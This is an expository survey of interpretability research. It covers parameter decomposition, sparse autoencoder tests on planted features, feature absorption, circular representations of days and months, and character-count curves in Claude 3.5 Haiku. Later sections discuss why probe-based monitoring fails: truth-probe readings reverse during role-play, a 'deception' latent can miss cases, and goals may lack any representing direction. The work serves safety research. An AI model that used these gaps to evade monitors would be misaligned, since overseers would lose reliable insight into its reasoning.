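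Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 weight matrices, excluding those that convert tokens to vectors and back, into 38,912 pieces. Only 9,972 were ever noticeably important, and an average of 205 were in use per token. When the team varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, the number that became active at least once per million tokens stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000. In transcoders trained on the same model, the number of live latents grew with the size of the dictionary. The stable count is encouraging because it suggests that the number of pieces depends on the network rather than the researcher's choice, but it doesn't show that different runs found the same pieces.

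The pieces reproduce the model imperfectly. The original model's prediction error was 2.71. The error rose to 2.84 when the team weakened unimportant pieces at random, and to 3.02 when they kept only pieces with an importance above 0.5. The original model had matched those two figures after 27 and 8 percent of its training, respectively. When the adversary searched for 320 steps instead of 20, the divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's rose from 0.83 to 40. Some pieces that VPD marks as unimportant therefore matter in certain combinations. This result falls well short of the goal, although Braun and colleagues argue that complete resistance to the adversary might not be desirable.

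The same paper has some of the latest results for transcoders. When each method replaced or decomposed all four MLPs, VPD lost less accuracy than per-layer and cross-layer transcoders with the same number of active units. This comparison favoured VPD because it was trained on the model's output, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer. When the team trained and tested the methods on a range of objectives, VPD no longer led consistently, but the transcoders overfitted to whichever objective they were trained on and VPD did not. In a test where a language model had to find the input that didn't belong among those that activate a unit, VPD's pieces scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents, provided the team ignored importances below 0.1.

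VPD can also split attention layers into pieces, which has been difficult for transcoders. Most of the pieces it found there span several attention heads. As a further check, Braun and colleagues edited some pieces by hand, and the model's emoticon predictions changed as they intended.

In a forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The paper's October 2026 version still leaves larger models and image-processing networks to future work. Gemma 2 2B, which has hundreds of sparse autoencoders available, is more than 30 times the size of the model that VPD decomposed. Shi and colleagues report that no outside group has yet audited the method.

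## Do sparse dictionaries recover the directions a network uses?

Training a sparse autoencoder always produces a dictionary, whether or not the network uses the directions in it. Nobody has a complete list of a real network's features to check the dictionary against. But researchers can create a test with a known answer by choosing a set of directions, adding them together to make artificial activation vectors, and training an autoencoder on those vectors.

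### Planted directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions, with random strengths. The setup favoured the autoencoders because they had as many latents as there were directions, their target was 20 active latents at a time, and the directions occurred independently of each other.

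In the more realistic of two versions, the most common features were active in about 6 percent of activations and the rarest in about 3 per million. All four designs tested explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the planted directions, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka only 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered directions belonged to the most common features.

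The uneven frequencies explain part of this. A missing feature adds to the reconstruction error only when it is active, so rare features add little to the average error. In this experiment, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all the times a feature is active, and the rarest 57 percent for only about 1.4 percent. An autoencoder can therefore leave out more than half of the features with almost no increase in average error.

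In the other version, every feature was equally common, so this explanation doesn't apply. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the directions. The other three designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK's dictionary, for example, had a close match (a dot product above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 directions.

A rough calculation shows how the wrong directions can explain so much of the variance. Suppose we draw 3,200 random directions unrelated to the planted ones, scale any activation to length 1, and pick the 20 random directions that point most nearly towards it. Their dot products with the activation average about 0.28. When we add these 20 directions together, the parts along the activation build up, while the larger perpendicular parts point different ways and largely cancel. With the best scaling, the sum accounts for about 60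 percent of the activation's squared length. An explained variance of 67 percent is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary this large contains any of the right directions.

Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because it must use exactly 20 latents on every activation, which allows fewer alternative solutions. They don't expect the advantage to carry over to language models, where TopK was no easier to distinguish from partly random dictionaries than the other designs were.

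Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, planted directions that occur more like concepts do in language. Their data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. About two thirds of the features form trees, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and never together with another breed. The dictionaries had only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

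They scored each latent as a detector of the planted feature closest to it. The F1 score combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects, and a perfect detector scores 1. The best design, Matryoshka, scored about 0.88. Linear probes trained on labelled examples of the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.97. This comparison favours the dictionaries, because the score ignores the at least 12,000 features that have no latent.

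Reconstruction quality was a poor guide to feature recovery here too. Matryoshka autoencoders matched the planted features best but reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit autoencoders choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They produced the best reconstructions, but their latents matched the planted features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, matching pursuit explained more of the variance, but its latents had less accurate directions and detected the features less accurately. It seems to have used the overlaps to fit the activations with the wrong directions.

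Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this benchmark and got a different ranking, with TopK closest to the planted directions and Matryoshka furthest from them. The two groups used different measures and different numbers of active latents, so it isn't clear which design recovers features best.

A dictionary may fail on a language model because the model doesn't represent its features as directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that this can't explain a failure on planted data, where the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction.

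### Familiar features in new combinations

If a dictionary contains the right directions, it should still work when familiar features occur together for the first time. Suppose the training data includes features 1 and 2 together, and features 2 and 3 together, but never features 1 and 3 together. An autoencoder could then learn to detect feature 1 partly from the presence of feature 2, and this shortcut would fail when feature 1 appeared with feature 3.

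Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested sparse dictionaries using planted features. For each method, they used the estimated feature values to predict whether feature 1 exceeded one half, and measured accuracy on feature combinations missing from the training data. A sparse search given the planted directions was right about 97 percent of the time, even with 10,000 features. The activations therefore contained enough information to solve the task. Predictions from sparse autoencoder latents were not consistently more accurate than those from an ordinary linear probe on the activations.

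An autoencoder could fail here because its directions are wrong or because its encoder assigns them the wrong coefficients. To find out which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the learned directions and replaced the encoder with the sparse search. This barely improved recovery, so the main problem was the directions.

They also tried a classical method that alternates between searching for each activation's feature values and adjusting the directions. With up to about 500 features, it learned good directions, and its predictions on the new combinations were right 92 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the linear probe. But with 5,000 features, its directions had an average dot product of only about 0.25 with the planted ones. Sparse search works if someone supplies the directions, as the theory predicts, but neither method could learn a large set of them.

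The classical method did slightly better than the alternatives on a real model, Gemma 2 2B. Across eight text-classification tasks, probes on the method's feature values averaged 95.8 percent accuracy, compared with 95.6 percent for probes on the activations and 94.6 percent for probes on a TopK autoencoder's latents. These tasks didn't involve new combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark of ordinary text holds out known combinations.

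### Chess and Othello

Board games are an intermediate case between planted data and language, because the network learns its own representation but we know many of the facts it has to represent. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied two small language models trained only on lists of moves, one from chess games and one from Othello games. Even so, linear probes can read the positions of the pieces from the models' activations almost perfectly.

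Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on each model and scored them in two ways. To measure coverage, they found the single latent that best detects each fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and averaged the F1 scores. To measure board reconstruction, they tried to recover the whole position by combining all the latents that are at least 95 percent reliable when they activate.

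The best coverage was 0.48 for chess and 0.52 for Othello, compared with 0.98 and 0.99 for linear probes. Board reconstruction scores were much higher, at 0.85 for chess and 0.95 for Othello. The dictionaries evidently held most of the information about the board, but usually did not have one latent for each fact. Latents that respond to common arrangements of several pieces would produce this pattern, because such a latent reliably indicates each piece in its arrangement but does not respond when those pieces appear in other arrangements.

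These scores depend on which facts the researchers listed. Some latents responded to properties not tied to a single square, such as a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board, and coverage of squares does not count those. But the dictionaries did reflect what the networks had learned. When Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on a network with random weights, coverage fell to 0.11 for chess and 0.27 for Othello, and board reconstruction fell to 0.01 and 0.08.

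### Dictionaries with random parts

No comparable list of facts exists for language models, so researchers rely on indirect scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes that only synthetic models allow a direct check on whether such scores reflect a dictionary's quality. Korznikov and colleagues instead tested the scores on real models, by building dictionaries with parts that stayed random or nearly random and measuring how much worse these scored than fully trained ones.

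Three kinds of test matter most here. In the interpretability test, one language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate the latent. In the probing test, the researcher picks the single latent that best indicates a concept and measures how accurately it classifies texts. Random guessing would score 0.5 on both tests. In the editing test, the researcher changes latents to alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language its people speak. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

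The best partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 in probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 in editing. These scores come from different dictionaries, so they don't establish that training adds little. The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active latents in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| Dictionary | What training can change | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
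|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Encoder and directions | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Encoder, and directions within a limit | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | Encoder only | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | Thresholds and directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No partly random dictionary comes close to the trained one on every measure. The frozen decoder, which did best in probing, was the worst at editing. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the random baselines "match" trained dictionaries is therefore too strong, although many of the gaps are surprisingly small.

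The evidence from the frozen decoder is also limited because its encoder is still trained. The decoder's directions are random, but the encoder can learn which inputs should activate each latent, and the interpretability and probing tests measure only what activates a latent. A good score on these tests therefore shows that they provide little information about the directions, but it doesn't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

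The frozen encoder is a stricter control for these two tests, because each latent responds to a random mixture of neurons and training can adjust only its threshold. It scored clearly lower in probing, and only about 30 percent of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. That is still a lot for random mixtures. Annotators similarly found patterns along random directions in BERT.

The soft-frozen decoder's directions must keep a dot product of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions, but training can still move them substantially toward features. At this limit, a unit vector can have a dot product of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a dot product of only about 0.02, so training can make a latent's dot product with a feature about 30 times larger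 than chance would.

Korznikov and colleagues calculated that a soft-frozen dictionary has almost no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but this doesn't rule out a partial match. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a dot product of 0.31 with a feature. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so small changes of direction seem to be enough for these tests.

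In some layers, the editing test could hardly distinguish a working dictionary from a broken one. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because it preserves every other fact. In a later layer of Gemma, fully trained dictionaries scored 0.51 and the partly random ones scored 0.49 to 0.51. In Llama 3 8B, one frozen dictionary explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet it scored 0.485 in editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained one.

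*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2025) found a clearer difference with a more specific test. Makelov, Lange and Nanda tested whether editing latents could control the circuit that GPT-2 uses to identify the right name in a sentence. An autoencoder with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than one with a trained decoder. Learned directions seem to matter when the test depends on how a particular computation works, though this result comes from one task in one small model.

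Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders. They recommend training the same random baselines alongside any new design and judging the gap between them on each test separately.

### How sparsity can merge features

Even a perfectly trained autoencoder can learn the wrong directions if they give a lower loss than the right ones. This happens when one feature occurs only with another. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so a feature for "short" never occurs without the feature "starts with S".

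Suppose feature 1 has direction w₁ = (1, 0) and feature 2 has direction w₂ = (0, 1). Feature 2 occurs only with feature 1, and each has the value 1 when present. Feature 1 occurs alone on 30 percent of inputs, both occur on 20 percent, and neither occurs on the rest. An autoencoder with two latents could learn the true directions, or it could keep w₁ and replace w₂ with a merged direction halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71). When both features are present, the activation is (1, 1), which is 1.41 times the merged direction, so the autoencoder can reconstruct it with one latent instead of two.

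| Features present | Share of inputs | Penalty with true directions | Penalty with merged direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 alone | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average | | 0.7 | 0.58 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them. Merging lowers the penalty from 0.7λ to 0.58λ, so training favours the merged direction. Because feature 2 never occurs alone, the dictionary never has to represent w₂ by itself and needs no extra latent.

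The encoder can easily produce the activations this requires. With encoder weights (1, −1), the latent for w₁ has an activation of 1 when feature 1 occurs alone and 0 when both features occur. With encoder weights (0, 1.41), the merged latent has activations of 0 and 1.41 in the same two cases. The latent for w₁ points exactly along feature 1's direction and activates only when feature 1 is present, but it misses 40 percent of the feature's occurrences.

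Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They first showed it with four planted, perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature could occur only with another, those two features' latents changed as in the example, and the other two latents stayed correct.

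They then looked for absorption in language models by having the models name the first letters of words. One dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has a latent that seems to stand for "starts with S", but it stays inactive on the word "short". Another latent, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead. Its direction has a dot product of 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the probe's direction.

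Ablating the "short" latent affected the model's preference for the letter S by far more than ablating any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed the part of the latent's direction along the probe, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The latent was therefore supplying the information about the first letter, even though a description based on its activations would mention only the word "short".

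Absorption appeared in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other groups had released. Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. This is a particular problem for anyone who wants a latent to detect every case of something, such as deception, because the cases it misses can look arbitrary and won't appear in a list of its strongest examples.

Splitting is a milder problem than absorption. A feature with one latent in a small dictionary often has several more specific latents in a larger one. For example, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with a capital L and words starting with a lowercase l. Someone who notices both can combine them to detect the letter, whereas the gaps left by absorption are much harder to find.

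### Do different dictionaries agree?

If larger dictionaries only split existing latents, a small dictionary could still be complete but coarser. Leask and colleagues tested this by adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If an added latent improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the dictionary now represents the same information twice, and the new latent should replace an old one instead. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768.

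The larger dictionaries contained many latents that added information missing from the smaller ones, and many that replaced latents the smaller ones already had. In GPT-2, adding latents whose dot product with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Some of the replacements were finer versions of a single latent from the smaller dictionary, but others resembled several of its latents. This suggests that the larger dictionary had combined features instead of splitting them. The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations.

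To examine the combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary's latents. It split many of these directions, including the one for "Einstein", into parts that resembled latents from smaller dictionaries. Small dictionaries therefore miss features, and large ones contain latents that can be divided further. Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether a unique, complete set of indivisible units exists.

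Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. When Paulo and Belrose changed only the random starting weights, just 30 percent of the latents recurred. Experiments by Korznikov and colleagues suggest this may happen because training can reach a good reconstruction near almost any starting point. After 5 percent of its training, most of the directions in one of their autoencoders were still close to their random starting values, yet it already explained 80 percent of the variance, compared with 86 percent at the end of training.

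The runs disagree only partly. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents lie in subspaces that recur from run to run. Repeating the training can expose arbitrary choices, but agreement between runs doesn't guarantee that a direction is correct. Absorption lowers the loss whatever the starting weights are, so every run could learn the same merged direction.

### The part that dictionaries leave out

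The reconstructions of Claude 3 Sonnet's activations left as much as 35 percent of the variance unexplained. This remainder could consist of features with their own directions, even though the autoencoder didn't capture them. In the planted data, every activation was exactly a sum of planted directions, and the autoencoders still left 29 percent of the variance unexplained.

Leask and colleagues' experiments show that some of the remainder in real models consists of features that a larger dictionary would include. But larger dictionaries may not remove all of it. Engels and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), found that larger dictionaries do poorly on mostly the same pieces of text as smaller ones. A linear function of the activation could predict about half of the error vector. The other half seemed to contain fewer features missing from the dictionary,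 but it still accounted for a proportional share of the rise in the model's prediction error when reconstructions replaced the real activations. This half may come partly from mistakes by the encoder, and partly from features that don't fit on a single direction, such as those that vary along a curve.

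## Is one direction enough to represent a concept?

The days of the week fit badly on a single direction. Suppose a layer's readings along that direction ran from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday. Sunday and Monday would be as far apart as possible, although they are consecutive days. Adding three days to Saturday would give 9, and the network would need another step to turn 9 into 2, the reading for Tuesday.

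A circle avoids both problems. If the seven days lie in order around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), each is 51.4 degrees from the next. Moving forward by some number of days means rotating by that many steps. Saturday is at 257.1 degrees and three days add 154.3, which makes 411.4. Subtracting a full turn of 360 degrees leaves 51.4, which is Tuesday. In coordinates, rotating (x, y) by an angle θ gives

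(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ)

For Saturday, at (−0.22, −0.97), and an angle of 154.3 degrees, the result is Tuesday's position, (0.62, 0.78).

Representing the days of the week as points on a circle requires a plane, because one direction gives only part of each point's position. Tuesday and Sunday both have a reading of 0.62 along Monday's direction. They differ only along the perpendicular direction, where their readings are 0.78 and −0.78. Tilting the first direction slightly would give every day its own reading, but the readings would not follow the order of the week.

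### Circles in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in language models. They grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders by the angles between their directions, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the plot for one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and the plots for two other groups showed the same for the months and for the years of the 20th century. The days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, an open language model.

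Points in a plane could still come from two ordinary one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could fail this test because they may vary independently, and dog breeds could fail it because only one applies at a time. Real activations meet the definition only approximately, so they scored how close each group came. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Engels and colleagues could not explain why they found so few other interpretable groups.

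They then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, about the same as guessing, so a model can have these circles without being able to calculate with them.

For Mistral and Llama, the researchers fitted a plane in which the activation at the word "Monday" gave Monday's position on a circle. They changed this position to another day's and replaced the part of the activation outside the plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation vector at that word. Tests of other points in the plane suggested that Mistral encodes the day in the point's angle. The circle can also represent times between the days. For example, the activation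 for "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday.

The plane found by grouping latents also worked. In the layer where the autoencoder was trained, it raised the new answer's score to an average of 2.01 above the old answer's, compared with 2.58 for the plane fitted to labelled days. Two layers earlier, its gap was still 2.32, while the plane fitted in the later layer no longer worked. The grouped latents may therefore have captured something less specific to one layer.

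These results don't show that the models rotate the day's position. To rotate it by a varying number of days, a network has to multiply the day's coordinates by the sine and cosine of an angle that depends on the number. Patching the day's position tests whether later layers use the plane, but not how they combine that position with the number. The subtitle of a 2026 paper by Feucht and colleagues, "Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts", suggests a method other than rotation.

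### Could separate features form the same circle?

A circle can also appear when every month has its own one-dimensional feature. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small autoencoder on lists showing which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage of Wikipedia. The autoencoder had to compress each list into 1,000 numbers and then reconstruct it. Each word was a separate feature by construction, yet the directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order.

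The months form a circle because neighbouring months often appear in the same passage. January, for example, occurs more often with December and February than with August. A network without enough dimensions to give each month its own direction can keep only the few combinations of months that account for most of the variation, as PCA does. Elhage and colleagues had already seen toy networks collapse correlated features into their main component when dimensions were very scarce. When the correlations run in a cycle, the two main components form a plane in which the months lie on a circle.

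In a simpler experiment, Prieto and colleagues varied the number of dimensions available to a network representing 12 features correlated in a cycle. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the features formed a circle. With 6 to 10, the network arranged them in opposite pairs and used its ReLU to remove interference. With 12, each feature had its own dimension.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle mathematically for simple models that learn word vectors from how often pairs of words occur together. Suppose this tendency depends only on the number of months between two months. In a table of these tendencies, each row is then the previous row shifted by one place. The main components of any such table are sine and cosine waves, and the slowest pair is the strongest if the tendency falls off exponentially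 with distance. Month number t therefore has the coordinates

a cos(2πt/12), a sin(2πt/12)

where a is a constant, and these trace a circle. Faster and weaker waves add ripples in further dimensions. The predicted shapes closely matched those in language models as well as in word vectors. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including one that arranges musical chords in the circle of fifths.

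It is hard to tell from the patching results whether the model uses one two-dimensional feature or many one-dimensional features squeezed into a plane. Moving the activation from Monday's position to Thursday's would change the angle of a single two-dimensional feature, but it would also change the values of seven separate day features.

Prieto and colleagues propose checking whether the shape reflects which features occur together in the data. In a network trained on addition with remainders, numbers formed a circle even though no pair of numbers was correlated in the data. The task can explain the circle, because the network needs the sine and cosine values to calculate the answer. When the researchers kept only the directions for these values and replaced the rest, over 90 percent of the dimensions, with averages, accuracy was still 94 percent. When they removed the sine and cosine directions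 instead, accuracy fell to 3 percent.

This test is inconclusive for months in a language model, because neighbouring months do occur together in text and so both explanations predict a circle. Deleting those co-occurrences from the training data doesn't settle the matter. When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia statistics, the months' word vectors, which had 1,000 dimensions, still formed a circle (the plot omits May). Words like "ski" and "beach" still occur with particular months, which is enough to recover the order.

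Changing the width of the layer would be more informative. If the circle comes from a lack of space, it should disappear once the layer is wide enough for each month to have its own direction, whereas a circle required for calculation should remain. Researchers could also examine the weights that take the plane as input, to see whether they rotate positions or look up each month separately. Both explanations may be partly right, since statistics could create a circle that a more capable model then learns to calculate with. This would fit GPT-2, which has circles but seems unable to calculate with them.

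### Counting characters along a curve

The case for shapes is stronger where researchers have traced how a model calculates with one. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line already contains.

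A linear probe can predict the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, but this doesn't show that a single direction represents the count. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, with six dimensions accounting for 95 percent of their variance. Replacing the activation's component in these six dimensions with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Ablating the six-dimensional subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

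Gurnee and colleagues argue that one direction would not be enough, partly because of limited resolution. If 150 counts were spaced far enough apart along a line, the largest would need an enormous activation, which is a problem because a transformer rescales its activations. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart without any count needing a very large activation.

The other reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width. Attention compares two vectors by their dot product, and if each number were stored along a single direction, this would amount to multiplying them. A count of 45 and a width of 50 would give 2,250, while a count of 45 and a width of 100 would give 4,500, even though the second line has 55 characters left. With curves, an attention head can rotate the counts so that each lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product is then highest when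 only a few characters remain. Several heads do this with different offsets, and their combined outputs give a precise estimate of the remaining space.

Such a curve may have a simple shape over only part of its length. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared a language model's character counts with an ideal helix. R² was 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150 but only 0.18 for counts from 20 to 300.

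### What dictionaries do with curves

The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has ten latents that together cover the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, with wider ranges at higher counts. At most counts two are active, and their relative strengths indicate where the count falls between them. An accurate description of any one latent would not show that it belongs to a curve.

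Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined this more generally in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* A dictionary can represent a curve with as few latents as the curve's subspace has dimensions, or it can "tile" the curve by giving each latent a short stretch. Across five autoencoder designs trained on Llama 3.1 8B, the dictionaries fell between these two solutions. Many latents covered overlapping stretches, and reconstructing a curve as well as possible took far more latents than its subspace had dimensions. On the curve for years, most dictionaries had some latents that tracked the final digit, and so were active every ten years, and others that tracked the decade.

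This may also help explain why repeated training runs produce different latents in the same subspaces, because several sets of latents can cover a curve equally well.

To recover the curve, researchers have to work out which latents belong together. Grouping latents by angle found the days of the week in GPT-2, but latents on one curve can point in very different directions. For example, the positions of Monday and Thursday on the circle have a dot product of −0.90. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperatures. Neither the angles between directions nor the correlations between the latents' activations separated the three concepts. Two statistics based on which latents are active together worked best.

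The simpler of these is the probability that one latent is active when another is. The other comes from the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It gives each latent i a state sᵢ, which is 1 if the latent is active and −1 if it isn't, and makes the probability of a whole pattern of states proportional to

exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

The first sum is over latents and the second is over pairs of latents. The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. After accounting for the other latents, the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend not to be. Latents on different stretches of the same curve tend not to be active together, so a strongly negative coupling can also show that two latents belong together.

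Nine latents are too few to show how reliable the method is. When Bhalla and colleagues applied it to a whole dictionary, it recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found an unexpected group that tracks how uncertain scientific measurements are. They still consider such grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the statistics less clear. They call for methods that learn the shapes directly.

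*Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly argues for studying the overlaps among all features together, since a list of separate directions does not show which features share a subspace. It cites an experiment in which researchers had to ablate 2,538 latents to make a small Gemma model refuse requests, because "backup" latents activated when others were suppressed.

### Does a direction keep its meaning in every context?

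Steering and monitoring usually rely on a fixed direction, whose readings should mean the same thing throughout a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, then measured activations along the probe's direction at later points in various conversations.

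In the first test, a user told the model that it was "opposite day", when every answer should be the reverse of the truth. After a few examples, false answers scored higher along the "factuality" direction than true ones. The probe might have learned which answer the model was expected to give, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a second probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions.

Readings along the improved direction also reversed. In one conversation, the model's part included claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually a claim to be a god. Afterwards, true answers to questions about chakras had lower readings than false ones, while readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers changed similarly, with accuracy falling from 78 percent to zero on the chakra questions and from 99 to 95 percent on general questions.

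The researchers supplied the conversation as if the model had written it. When the model played two sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the readings switched back and forth with the role. Science-fiction stories that the user openly requested had much less effect. This pattern suggests that the direction reflects what counts as true for the character the model is playing.

It is harder to tell whether the direction for truth itself moved. The main experiments tracked readings along a fixed direction, which could reverse because the model now represents truth along another direction, or because the same direction now represents the character's claims. If a new probe trained inside the conversation could still separate true answers from false ones, but along a different direction, then the direction for truth would have moved. The original probe would be equally unreliable as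 a lie detector in either case.

The effect of steering can also change with context. In some of Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, pushing activations along the same direction had opposite effects on behaviour at different points in a conversation. They did not establish why, but the effect of a push can easily depend on the activation it starts from. For example, in a network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, activation space divides into regions according to which later neurons output zero. Within each region, the rest of the network acts as one linear function, so a push has the same effect throughout the region, but its effect can change at the boundary.

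Engels and colleagues describe a 2022 proposal by Black and colleagues to interpret networks through these regions. Researchers would trust a direction only in parts of the space with few boundaries. The division into regions is exact for simple ReLU networks but at best approximate for transformers, which also contain attention and rescaling.

### Does everything a network computes have a direction?

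Circles and curves do not refute the idea that activation vectors are sums of features. Engels and colleagues propose a version of the sum in which each feature can have several coordinates:

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + Vₘfₘ

Here fᵢ is a short list of numbers, such as a day's two coordinates on the circle, and the columns of Vᵢ are the directions that span its subspace. If every list has only one number, this is the original linear representation hypothesis.

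The strong feature hypothesis goes much further, holding that everything a network computes decomposes into features stored along directions, each with a meaning that people could describe. If so, a complete list of features would fully describe the network, and we could check whether it was safe by reviewing the list. Finding thousands of useful directions doesn't establish the hypothesis, because it doesn't show how much of the computation happens in some other way.

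Such a list might miss knowledge that a system uses without explicitly representing it. For example, AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess system, chooses its moves partly by searching through many possible continuations. It may choose one move over another because of how hundreds of these continuations turn out, without any activation that represents the reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit, as opposed to explicit knowledge, which a system stores as a rule or a fact. Similarly, many small circuits in a neural network could together make it follow the rule for how a knight moves, without any of them representing the rule.

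Even an explicit variable may have no meaning outside the computation that uses it. For example, a program might count how many times it has repeated a step, and nobody could identify this counter by looking at the program's inputs. Finding a direction also doesn't explain how the network computes it. A direction for Arabic text might depend on the alphabet alone or on grammar as well.

A system can have a property without having a direction that represents it, and this matters most for properties like having a goal. Bacteria behave in ways that help them reproduce, but they do not represent reproduction as a goal. An AI system could likewise pursue a goal consistently without having a direction for it, and a search through its features would then miss the goal.

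The best reply is that a computation that takes several layers must store its intermediate results in the activation vectors, because later layers of a transformer can use only what earlier layers have put there. Researchers can then look for the connections between those results. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues traced how latents for the character count and the line width activate latents for the remaining space, which combine with latents for the planned next word to predict a line break. These connections reveal the rule, even if no single direction represents it.

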